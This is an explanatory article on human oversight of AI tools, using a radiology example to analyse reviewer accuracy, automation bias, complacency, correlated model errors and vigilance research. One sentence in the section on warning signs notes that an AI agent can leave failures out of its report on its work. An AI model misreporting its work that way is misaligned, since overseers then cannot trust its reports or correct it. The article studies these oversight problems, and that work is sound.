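# Human oversight of AI systems: how relying on an AI changes the task of checking it

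## What a person checking an AI system is asked to do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which an organisation gives someone the job of monitoring the system and intervening to keep the risks of using it acceptably low. Hospitals, banks and welfare offices depend on this oversight. Anyone with that job is an overseer. An overseer who checks individual outputs or actions, usually before they take effect, is a reviewer.

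Gaube and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives at an emergency department and has a CT scan of the head. An AI tool analyses the scan for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding inside the skull), highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a bleed. A radiologist then looks at the scan and the tool's result and writes the diagnosis. Suppose the tool reports no bleeding, but there is a small bleed. The radiologist's review helps the patient only if four things go right.

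First, she has to notice the bleed. The tool has highlighted nothing, so she has to search the whole scan herself. A false alarm is easier to check, since the tool marks the spot. Then she has to judge whether the bright patch is blood, calcium, or an artefact of the scanner, and decide whether she is confident enough in her reading to overrule the tool. Finally, she has to change the report and alert the clinicians while treatment can still help.

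Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and they list what each step needs. Monitoring fails if the relevant information is hidden or late, or if the overseer overlooks or misreads it. Intervention fails if she lacks the skill or authority, or if no workable remedy exists at that moment. An error is corrected only if every step succeeds, so modest failure rates compound. If each of the four steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about two in three errors are corrected.

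The radiologist in this example uses the tool to reach a diagnosis and also oversees the tool. Many reviewers have both roles, which matters because the output they are supposed to check is also supposed to help them.

### Before, during and after

Checking can happen at different moments, and the moment determines what a catch is worth.

The radiologist approves each output before it takes effect, so people in the field describe her as "in the loop". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, treats review at this point as potentially the most consequential kind in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. It is also the slowest kind. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval of every decision turns into rubber-stamping when the volume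 gets high enough.

An overseer "on the loop", such as a safety driver in a self-driving car, watches a running system and steps in when something looks wrong. The system doesn't wait for her approval, so it keeps most of the speed of automation, but the oversight works only if she is paying attention and has time to take over.

An auditor reviews a sample of past decisions, or totals over weeks. In the hospital, this could be a senior radiologist who rereads old cases, or a safety officer who watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy. Audits scale well, but, as the EDPS points out, the decisions have already taken effect, and a person whose case falls outside the sample may never learn of the mistake. An audit can reduce future errors, for instance by prompting the developer to retrain the system.

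An organisation can easily combine these arrangements, for example by approving high-stakes outputs one by one and auditing the rest. The arithmetic below applies most directly to approval before an output is used, when catching an error keeps it from affecting that case.

### Four ways a review can end

An AI output is correct or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses the names in the table for them. Three rates determine how often each outcome occurs. The error rate, p, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, h, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The false-rejection rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

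| AI output | Reviewer | Name | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Correct adherence | (1 − p)(1 − f) |
| Right | Rejects | Detrimental override | (1 − p)f |
| Wrong | Accepts | Detrimental adherence | p(1 − h) |
| Wrong | Rejects | Corrective override | ph |

Over-reliance is accepting an incorrect output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. A sceptical reviewer can therefore also cause harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with possibly fatal results.

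Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found them split over whether these definitions should take into account the person's own first judgement. Suppose the radiologist would have missed the bleed even without the tool. On the traditional definition she over-relied, because she accepted a wrong output. On a newer definition we can't judge her reliance from this case, since she and the tool made the same mistake. The newer definition is better for working out whether the AI caused the error, but it requires a record of what the person thought before she saw the AI's answer, which most workplaces don't keep. The traditional definition needs only the AI's output, the final decision and the truth. We use it here because the patient is equally badly off whether or not the AI caused the error.

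Two further terms describe how a reviewer comes to accept a wrong output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. The radiologist shows it if she sees the bright patch and suspects blood, but drops the thought because the tool found nothing. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, typically after it has worked well for some time. She shows it if the tool has been right for months and she skims the scan and misses the patch. Both cases are counted in the same row of the table, so counting outcomes doesn't distinguish them. The remedies may well differ, though, because automation bias affects how she judges and decides, while complacency affects what she notices.

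### When review raises accuracy

Without a reviewer, the share of correct outputs is 1 − p. Now add a reviewer, and assume that she corrects every error she catches and spoils every correct output she rejects. Two kinds of wrong result remain: the errors that she missed, and the correct outputs that she overturned. So

accuracy after review = 1 − p(1 − h) − (1 − p)f.

Subtracting the original 1 − p leaves the change that review makes, which is ph − (1 − p)f. Review therefore raises accuracy only when

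p × h > (1 − p) × f.

The left side is the errors she removes and the right side is the errors she adds.

A hypothetical reviewer catches half of all errors (h = 0.5) and wrongly overturns one correct output in fifty (f = 0.02). These values are illustrative, not measured. If she checks 1,000 outputs from a system with a 10% error rate, she catches 50 of the 100 wrong outputs and wrongly overturns 18 of the 900 correct ones. The number of wrong results falls from 100 to 68, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93.2%.

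If the system improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong and the reviewer's skill stays the same, her review makes the results worse. Among 1,000 outputs, she corrects 5 of the 10 wrong ones but introduces errors into about 20 of the 990 correct ones. The number of wrong results rises from 10 to about 25, and accuracy falls from 99% to roughly 97.5%.

For this reviewer, the crossover is at an error rate of f/(h + f), or about 3.8%. Below that rate, correct outputs so outnumber wrong ones that she rejects more correct outputs than wrong ones, even with a small false-rejection rate. A reviewer who rejects at random (h equal to f) does worse, lowering accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

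A checker who is told to be more suspicious tends to reject more right outputs along with more wrong ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem in signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. In this theory, the share of wrong outputs she rejects (h) is the hit rate, and the share of right outputs she rejects (f) is the false-alarm rate. The theory separates how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence she demands before she rejects one (her criterion). A warning to be careful may shift her criterion without changing her sensitivity.

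Such a shift can turn a helpful review into a harmful one. Suppose our reviewer lowers her criterion until she catches 80% of errors instead of 50%. In the theory's standard model, where the evidence for right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, her false-rejection rate rises from 2% to about 11%. If the AI's error rate is 10%, she now removes 8 errors per hundred outputs but adds about 10 by rejecting correct ones. To catch more errors while rejecting fewer correct outputs, she needs something that raises her sensitivity, such as more time, more skill or better evidence.

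### What the formula takes for granted

The assumption that every caught error gets corrected fails most easily. It holds in a yes-or-no task, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, but it can fail when there are many ways to be wrong. A radiologist might correctly reject the tool's account of a bleed and then misidentify its location herself. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, make the same point about replacing one AI answer with another. They count rescues (wrong to right) and regressions (right to wrong), and a change from one wrong answer to another leaves accuracy unchanged. If our reviewer corrects only half of the errors she catches, her gain at the 10% error rate shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.7.

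A reviewer may also reject a wrong output for a bad reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models in the overseer's role, therefore records separately whether a rejection names the actual fault. The same distinction seems worth making for human reviewers, since someone who rejects an output out of general suspicion doesn't know what to fix.

The worked example also held h and f fixed while p fell from 10% to 1%. This probably overstates the reviewer's performance, because people tend to detect a smaller share of errors when errors become rare. The calculation assumes that each output is objectively right or wrong, as it is when an AI reports whether a scan shows a bleed. Whether a social media post is toxic is partly a matter of judgement, and for such cases the EDPS recommends giving reviewers explicit criteria for a good decision.

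The assumption that all errors are equally harmful has the largest practical consequences. The EDPS contrasts a bank that flags a legitimate payment as fraud, which annoys a customer, with a hospital that misses a breast cancer, which may kill a patient. Accounting for this difference means multiplying each side of the inequality by the harm involved: p × h × (harm avoided per catch) against (1 − p) × f × (harm caused per false rejection). At the 1% error rate, where review lowered accuracy, it still does more good than harm if a missed error is at least four times as bad as a false rejection. With brain haemorrhages that seems very likely, at least when the error is a missed bleed and the false rejection only leads to a second look. At the 10% error rate, where review raised accuracy, it does more harm than good if a false rejection is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a missed error.

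The formula also omits the reviewer's time. For costs that differ from place to place, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) suggests calculating the price of an error at which the decision would change, rather than choosing a price in advance. Suppose each review takes five minutes. At the 10% error rate, 100 reviews take 500 minutes and prevent a net 3.2 errors, so preventing one error takes about 156 minutes. Review is worthwhile if correcting an error later would take longer than that.

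Finally, the formula compares the reviewed system with the AI alone, but a hospital might care just as much about how it compares with the radiologist alone. If the radiologist would reach 95% accuracy without any tool, then a reviewed system at 93.2% is worse for patients, even though it is more accurate than the AI alone.

### Why organisations and lawmakers want a person there

The basic reason for human oversight is that AI systems make mistakes their developers did not foresee, and a person who knows the case may recognise one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) describes human oversight as a centrepiece of ethical guidelines and legislation on AI, particularly for high-risk uses, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues interpret the overseer's role as dealing with the risk that remains after technical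 safeguards. The overseer also makes judgements about fairness that lawmakers are reluctant to leave to software.

Organisations may also use a human reviewer to have someone to blame when the system fails, a practice the EDPS warns against. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a decision is no longer automated because a person signs it. If the reviewer approves whatever the system recommends, the decision is in effect still automated. This is nominal oversight, in which a person formally approves the outputs but has little real chance of catching or stopping errors.

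The EDPS also objects to treating the reviewer as a safety net that excuses releasing a poor system, and the worked example supports this objection. The system with a 10% error rate reaches 93.2% accuracy after review, while the system with a 1% error rate reaches 99% with no reviewer. Review adds the most when the AI is bad, which can make a weak system with a diligent reviewer look like a sound arrangement.

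## How an AI system's errors differ from a human colleague's

The detection rate h and the false-rejection rate f depend on whose work the reviewer is checking. Suppose the radiologist from the emergency department also signs off a trainee's reports. Over the years she has learned which cases trip trainees up, how a report reads when the trainee is unsure, and when to ask whether anyone compared the scan with the old one. Some of these habits probably work on the AI tool too, but researchers have measured only some of the differences between the tool and the trainee.

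### Where the errors fall

A supervisor who can't reread everything rereads the hard cases. Suppose she has time to reread one case in five, and three-quarters of a trainee's errors are in the hardest fifth. Her review then covers three-quarters of the trainee's errors. If an AI tool's errors are spread evenly over easy and hard cases, the same review covers only one-fifth of them.

*Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts* argues that chatbots fail where an expert rarely would, because their knowledge is shallow and inflexible. The argument is theoretical and concerns chatbots as they were when the paper appeared.

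*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes a small measurement of how AI and human errors differ. In one experiment, people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an advisor, either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5, who had to defend an assigned answer. When that answer was true, GPT-5 still said something false in 4.8% of conversations, and human advisors did so in 35%. The human advisors' false statements were spread over many questions, while nearly half of GPT-5's lapses (11 of 23) concerned the same one, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to that size. GPT-5 repeatedly got the scaled height of Mount Everest wrong, for instance giving 0.15 mm when the right figure is about 0.04 mm.

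The model's errors were rarer than the human advisors' but more clustered. A reviewer can easily guard against a clustered error once she knows about it, but until then she may have no reason to check for it. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers couldn't tell whether the human advisors were mistaken or embellishing.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested a more dangerous kind of easy error. He wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When he asked four models for all significant findings, they reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported the life-threatening finding in only 8% to 53% of scenarios, depending on the model. People can miss things in a similar way. Shin cites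 an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest CT for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla in the image. His own results come from artificial scenarios and appear in a single-author preprint.

### Warning signs

A trainee who is unsure often shows it by hedging, leaving a field blank, or asking for help. *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts* argues that chatbots can't detect errors in their own thinking and signal them to others as people do. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, can also leave failures out of its report on its work.

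The experiment with human advisors and GPT-5 tentatively suggests that fluent errors are harder to catch. Human advisors won agreement 65% of the time when they defended a true answer and 33% when they defended a false one. GPT-5 won agreement 78% of the time for true answers and 63% for false ones. The gap was about half as large for GPT-5, but the difference between the two gaps wasn't statistically significant. Human advisors did worst (26%) when they defended a false answer that they had themselves rejected earlier, so their messages seem to have hinted that the answer was wrong.

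The models' messages also contained clues to whether the answers they defended were true. Across the experiments, models used mathematics and general principles more often when defending true answers, and more often began by acknowledging the other person's point of view when defending false ones. A reader would have to know about these patterns to use them. The researchers had instructed the models to defend the false answers, so ordinary mistakes may read differently.

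The radiologist can also ask a trainee questions. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a commentary by a team that studied physicians' use of advice, contrasts this kind of discussion with automated advice, which seldom allows it. Chatbots do allow it, but it isn't clear that this helps. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, 420 students either talked with an AI assistant or saw a one-line hint from it. On the last question, the assistant always argued against a correct answer that the student was confident about. Of the students who talked with it, 42% ended up agreeing, compared with 17% of those who saw only the hint.

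Conversation was still of some use. On the earlier questions, students who never learned the right answers accepted 81% of the assistant's true answers and 48% of its false ones. With hints, the students were no better at telling true from false. Talking to the assistant made them accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

Supervisors may also overestimate how well they understand a human colleague. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) describes an illusion in which people believe they understand human decision-making better than algorithmic decision-making. The radiologist's feeling that she understands her trainee might be partly this illusion.

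### One model in many places

Perhaps two of a hospital's twenty trainees would mistake a certain pattern of calcium for blood, but if an AI tool makes that mistake, every hospital using the tool has the problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this concern in 2021 as "algorithmic monoculture". As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises it, institutions that share a model have perfectly correlated errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes another of Kleinberg and Raghavan's results, that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each institution and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would.

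A second opinion is less useful when it comes from another copy of the same AI tool. If two readers each miss one bleed in five and their errors are independent, both will miss a given bleed only 4% of the time. Two identical copies of a tool with the same miss rate will both miss it 20% of the time, because they make the same errors on the same scan.

Getting a second opinion from another company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even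 when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

Identical copies of a model can be expected to repeat each other's errors, but it's less clear how much different models share errors compared with people. A tempting wrong answer attracts independent test-takers too, and doctors who learned from the same textbook presumably share some mistakes. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that any claim of "too much" agreement depends on what one takes independence to look like, and on which models and questions one includes. Kim and colleagues cite a direct comparison by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do, but similarity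 in creative responses isn't the same as shared factual error.

Shared judgements also affect the people being judged. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of that 20% must be weak applicants whom any competent recruiter would turn down, so the figure doesn't measure injustice. But it does show that applying to a second firm helps little when its model ranks people much as the first firm's did.

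Identical errors have an upside. When one hospital finds a fault and someone reports it, the developer may be able to fix it in every copy at once.

### When the tool changes

A reviewer's knowledge of a tool's weaknesses goes out of date when the developer updates it. Suppose the old version is wrong on 10% of scans, all of them scans of children. A radiologist who knows this rereads every child's scan and catches 90% of the errors, so 1% of scans end up with a wrong result. The new version is wrong on only 4% of scans, but its errors are scattered, and she catches half of them. Now 2% of scans end up with a wrong result (ignoring false rejections), twice as many as before, even though the tool makes fewer errors.

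The numbers in this argument are invented. Jones and colleagues did have to switch models during their research, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, because the older model had been deprecated. They knew about the change, but a hospital might not know if a supplier updated a tool and kept its name and screen layout the same. People also change, through illness or fatigue, but a hospital that replaced its trainee would almost certainly notice.

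### When the reviewer knows less than the worker

Supervisors usually know more than the people they supervise, but a person reviewing an AI tool's work may be less expert than the tool, or may be using it because no expert is available.

The effect of expertise on checking is well measured for physicians. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, two of which were wrong. Among the 138 radiologists, 28% diagnosed both of those cases correctly and 28% got both wrong. Among the 127 emergency and internal-medicine physicians, who had less expertise in reading X-rays, 17% diagnosed both correctly and 42% got both wrong. Two cases are too few to show how consistently any one physician resists wrong advice, but the difference between the groups is substantial.

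People also seem to rely on machines more when the machines' answers are harder to check. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three online experiments in which people relied more on algorithmic advice, relative to their peers' advice, as the task became harder.

A weak reviewer can also do damage by rejecting good work. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A human reviewer who judged the tool's answers against her own would have the same problem, and her false-rejection rate would rise as the tool became more accurate than she was. These problems also arise without AI, as when a hospital manager reviews a surgeon's decisions.

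### Accountability, asking for help and learning

A trainee who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to check her report before handing it in. An AI tool has no job to lose. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) reports an experiment with 806 people, who saw human advisors as more responsible than algorithmic ones. This perception affected their preference for a human advisor. That tells us what people want from an advisor they can share responsibility with, and doesn't tell us whether accountable workers make fewer errors that a reviewer would have to catch. (Accountability could also make a trainee hide her mistakes.)

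It is easier to get an AI system to refer uncertain cases to a person than to get a human colleague to ask for help, because a developer can build the referral into the software. However, this only works for errors that come with some measurable uncertainty.

A radiologist who corrects a trainee can hope for fewer such errors soon afterward, but an AI tool that doesn't store her correction will make the same error again unless the developer retrains it or someone changes its instructions. How much this adds to a reviewer's workload is still a matter of argument, and it depends on how the product handles feedback.

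### The same advice under different labels

Some of the difference between how people check a person's work and a machine's could come simply from being told which one produced it. To test this, researchers give people identical material and vary only its stated source.

In the physician study, human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed an AI had produced it, but their scepticism didn't help them catch errors, and their diagnoses were equally accurate under either label. Regardless of the label, radiologists did about 40% better with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better.

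Spatola's experiments in *Exploring the superiority of human expertise over algorithmic expertise* (2023) compared the influence of the two kinds of expertise. His later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), reports that both kinds shaped people's decisions and their confidence, and that human expertise had the stronger influence. The later article gives no figures, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

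*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated bad reasoning more highly when a label said that a person had written it. In the experiment, 505 people rated the logic of online comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. These fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label, so the AI label didn't make people more suspicious than no label did. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. People who saw comments credited to a person, with or without AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner.

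Financial advice shows a similar pattern. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), the same AI-written advice got higher ratings for overall quality with an "Expert" label than with none. But people sometimes favour algorithms when they have to pay for advice. When Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) let participants buy advice on stock prices, participants offered the most for an algorithm's advice, though it was no better than the alternatives. They kept overpaying even after detailed feedback.

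The label affects ratings and prices in different directions in different settings. It seems to have less effect on people's final decisions. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* reports that people preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences had no effect on how far the advice moved them. They were influenced more by how far the advice was from their own estimate and how confident the advisor was. Jones and colleagues didn't tell people who their advisor was, and about half of those with a human advisor thought it was an AI. Those people were about as likely to be persuaded as the rest.

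### Expecting machines to be faultless

Human-factors researchers use the term "perfect automation schema" for the expectation that a machine will perform almost without fault. Someone who holds this expectation has little reason to check the machine, at least until it visibly fails. The failure then counts heavily against the machine because it contradicts the expectation, whereas people expect a colleague to make occasional mistakes.

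Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in five studies that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. Participants watched forecasts being made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their own pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had just watched it outperform the person. Bogert and colleagues likewise found that people discounted bad advice more heavily when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labeled as coming from peers. Other experiments have found the reverse, called algorithm appreciation, in which people follow advice more readily if they think it comes from an algorithm.

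The two findings are compatible if people trust an AI at first and lose some of that trust when they see it make errors. In the advisor experiment, some people had an advisor who defended the right answer in only two of the first four conversations, and they learned the right answer after each one. Their agreement with GPT-5 fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while agreement with human advisors fell only from 50% to 45%.

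Without feedback, there was no such correction. In the student experiment, participants agreed on the final question 48% of the time with an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, and 38% of the time with one that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. A reviewer can therefore keep trusting an AI indefinitely if its errors stay hidden. After one embarrassing error, she may start rejecting its right answers too, which is the shift in criterion that raises both h and f.

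It may not be entirely irrational to lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see language models as more deterministic than human advisors, and so treat a model's past behaviour as a better guide to its future behaviour. A tool that misreads a pattern today may well misread the same pattern tomorrow, while a trainee who misreads it might just have been tired. That justifies distrusting the tool on similar cases, but it's a poor reason to drop a tool that is more accurate overall.

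### Checking people fails too

One could object that this contrast compares oversight of AI with an idealised version of human oversight. People are often bad at checking each other's work, and if the same things go wrong in both cases, AI's differences from people don't explain the failures.

Good evidence supports the objection. Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes a study by Cymek and Manzey in which pairs of people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person worked almost without error, the second checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

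Adding a second person also did little to reduce automation bias in an older experiment, reported in *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000). Two-person crews in a simulated flight task were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had failed to flag and to follow its wrong directives.

Cymek and colleagues then replaced the first checker with a robot. They had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half of the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. The marks covered every defect for the first three-quarters of the session, but then the robot missed five. On average, students working alone found 4.2 of those five, while students working after the robot found 3.3.

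The two groups searched almost the same area and took about the same time. The researchers think the students who followed the robot looked at the boards without properly taking in what they saw. If so, a manager can't use the logged time of a check to confirm that it was done carefully. The sample was small, and the comparison is based on five defects per person.

The second check was still worth having. The robot alone would have let 5 of 96 defects through, but with a student checking after it, only 1.7 got through. If those students had been as attentive as the ones working alone, the figure would have been about 0.8, so the lapse in attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects.

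This experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it can't show whether people loaf more behind a machine than behind a person. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags alone, with a person, or with a robot. Their output was the same in each case, though those with the robot tended to report the least effort. The partner's reliability may matter more than whether it's human. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier studies found no loafing behind a partner who was only moderately reliable, and that a bad partner can make people work harder. On this account, people check a good AI and a good colleague carelessly for the same reason, and attention also drops when errors become rare, whether a person or a machine makes them.

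### Differences of kind and of degree

The objection holds for most of the differences, because a hospital could reproduce them with human staff. Suppose it bought its scan reports from an agency of remote specialists who write polished prose, never phone, and know more than the radiologist who signs the reports off. She would not hear them hesitate, would struggle to judge their reasoning and, if they were usually right, would stop looking closely. They might also fail on odd cases and ignore her corrections. AI tools may have these problems to a greater degree, but the difference is only one of degree. Tremblay (2026), in *Shared Minds*, a review of research on human and artificial cognition, argues that even the divide between human understanding and machine pattern-matching is exaggerated.

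Exact copies of an AI system can work in every hospital in the country, and a different system can replace them all overnight under the same name. No agency could do either with human specialists, so these are differences in kind. The lack of anyone inside the tool who can bear responsibility is probably another, although its effect on how many errors get through is unknown.

Where an AI's errors differ from a colleague's only in degree, a hospital can use what people already know about double-checking each other. Errors that are copied across hospitals need a different approach, because a radiologist who sees one wrong report can't tell whether it's an isolated error or one the tool is making at every hospital that uses it. Someone has to collect errors across hospitals and record which version of the tool made them.

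## How high reliability and competing work reduce attention

The worked examples so far held the reviewer's detection rate fixed. In practice it tends to fall in long sessions, when errors are rare, and when other work competes for her attention. Psychologists call the first pattern the vigilance decrement, in which a person watching for rare events detects a smaller share of them over time. The second is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare. The third is complacency, which the opening section introduced.

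A radiologist who spends all afternoon signing off reports from a good AI tool may show all three effects at once, which is probably why people tend to treat them as one. But they come from different experiments and need different remedies. A break may undo the effect of an hour at the screen, but it doesn't address the effect of errors being rare.

### Watching for a long time

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, reports that these observers were skilled and motivated, yet missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

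Mackworth devised a simulated radar display, the Clock Test. A pointer moved around a clock-like face in single steps, and observers had to report an occasional double step. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments showed a similar pattern. The drop was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

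Detection falls further on some tasks than on others. A historical review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), reproduces results from three laboratories, each of which showed people about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect, which suggests that reminders to stay alert are a poor main safeguard.

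In these tasks the signal is brief, and an observer who misses the double step can't go back to look for it. Someone watching a running system, such as a safety driver, has much the same problem. The radiologist can look again, because her scan stays on the screen until she moves on.

### Looking for something rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had observers look for a tool in static, cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When few displays contained a tool, observers were much worse at finding it in those that did.

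In most laboratory searches before then, at least half of the displays had contained a target. Targets are much rarer in screening work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the example of breast screening in North America, where a radiologist can expect three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

A game in which players screen luggage for forbidden items suggests how large the effect can be. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. But professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem, since Wolfe, Brunelli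 and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too.

Results from the game also suggest that each kind of target has its own prevalence. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that up to 1% of mammograms may show cancer, while any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. The same must be true of AI errors. Even with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer would see each kind of error only once in a thousand outputs if the errors were split evenly among fifty kinds.

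Haste is the obvious explanation. People who seldom find anything give up sooner, and Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes shorter searches as part of the usual account. But haste can't be the whole story, because making people wait before they answer doesn't eliminate the effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list this among several remedies that failed. In another, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at yet, and they searched no more thoroughly. Video-recording people while they searched improved detection overall, but rare targets remained just as far behind common ones. (Planting known targets in the work did help.)

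### Having other work to do

The effects described in both of these literatures occur even without a machine that does the checking first. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) added such a machine in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

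Reliability in this experiment meant the share of malfunctions that the routine detected. It stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability.

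The researchers also had people monitor the systems with no other task. Detection was then very efficient, and the routine's reliability did not affect it.

This second result is more informative for anyone designing a reviewer's job. The missed failures are better explained by competition for attention than by trust alone, which should have caused people to miss failures in the single task too. Steering and fuel need constant handling, and neglecting them has visible consequences, while neglecting the automated routine usually doesn't. So when attention is short, people take it from the routine, perhaps deliberately to save effort. They can settle into a habit of rarely checking a routine whose reliability is constant, but one that gets much worse every twenty minutes gives them repeated reasons to look again.

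Reliability and workload can act together to reduce attention. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in outputs she checks carefully. When she has no other work, she checks every output carefully. When she is busy, she carefully checks 80% of the outputs from a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, but only 30% from a tool that is wrong 1% of the time.

| | Tool wrong 10% of the time | Tool wrong 1% of the time |
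|---|---|---|
| Checking is her only task | Catches 80%; 20 errors per 1,000 outputs get through | Catches 80%; 2 get through |
| She has other work | Catches 64%; 36 get through | Catches 24%; about 8 get through |

The other work nearly doubles the number of errors she misses with the worse tool and nearly quadruples it with the better one. Far fewer errors still get through in total with the better tool, so complacency is a poor reason to prefer the worse one. But if a hospital measured her detection rate with the better tool in a quiet room, it would expect her to catch 80% of errors, when she would catch only 24% on the ward.

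The example goes beyond what the experiment tested. Parasuraman and colleagues mainly compared constant reliability with changing reliability, not high with low. It is also hard to show that anyone checked less than the failures warranted, because that requires knowing how much checking was warranted. The researchers showed something weaker, that people could catch more failures under other conditions.

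Competing work may not always be necessary for attention to fall, either. In the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues, the students had only one task, yet those who checked boards after an almost faultless robot missed more defects than those who worked alone. One possible reason is that searching the boards was laborious, so attention could run short even within a single task.

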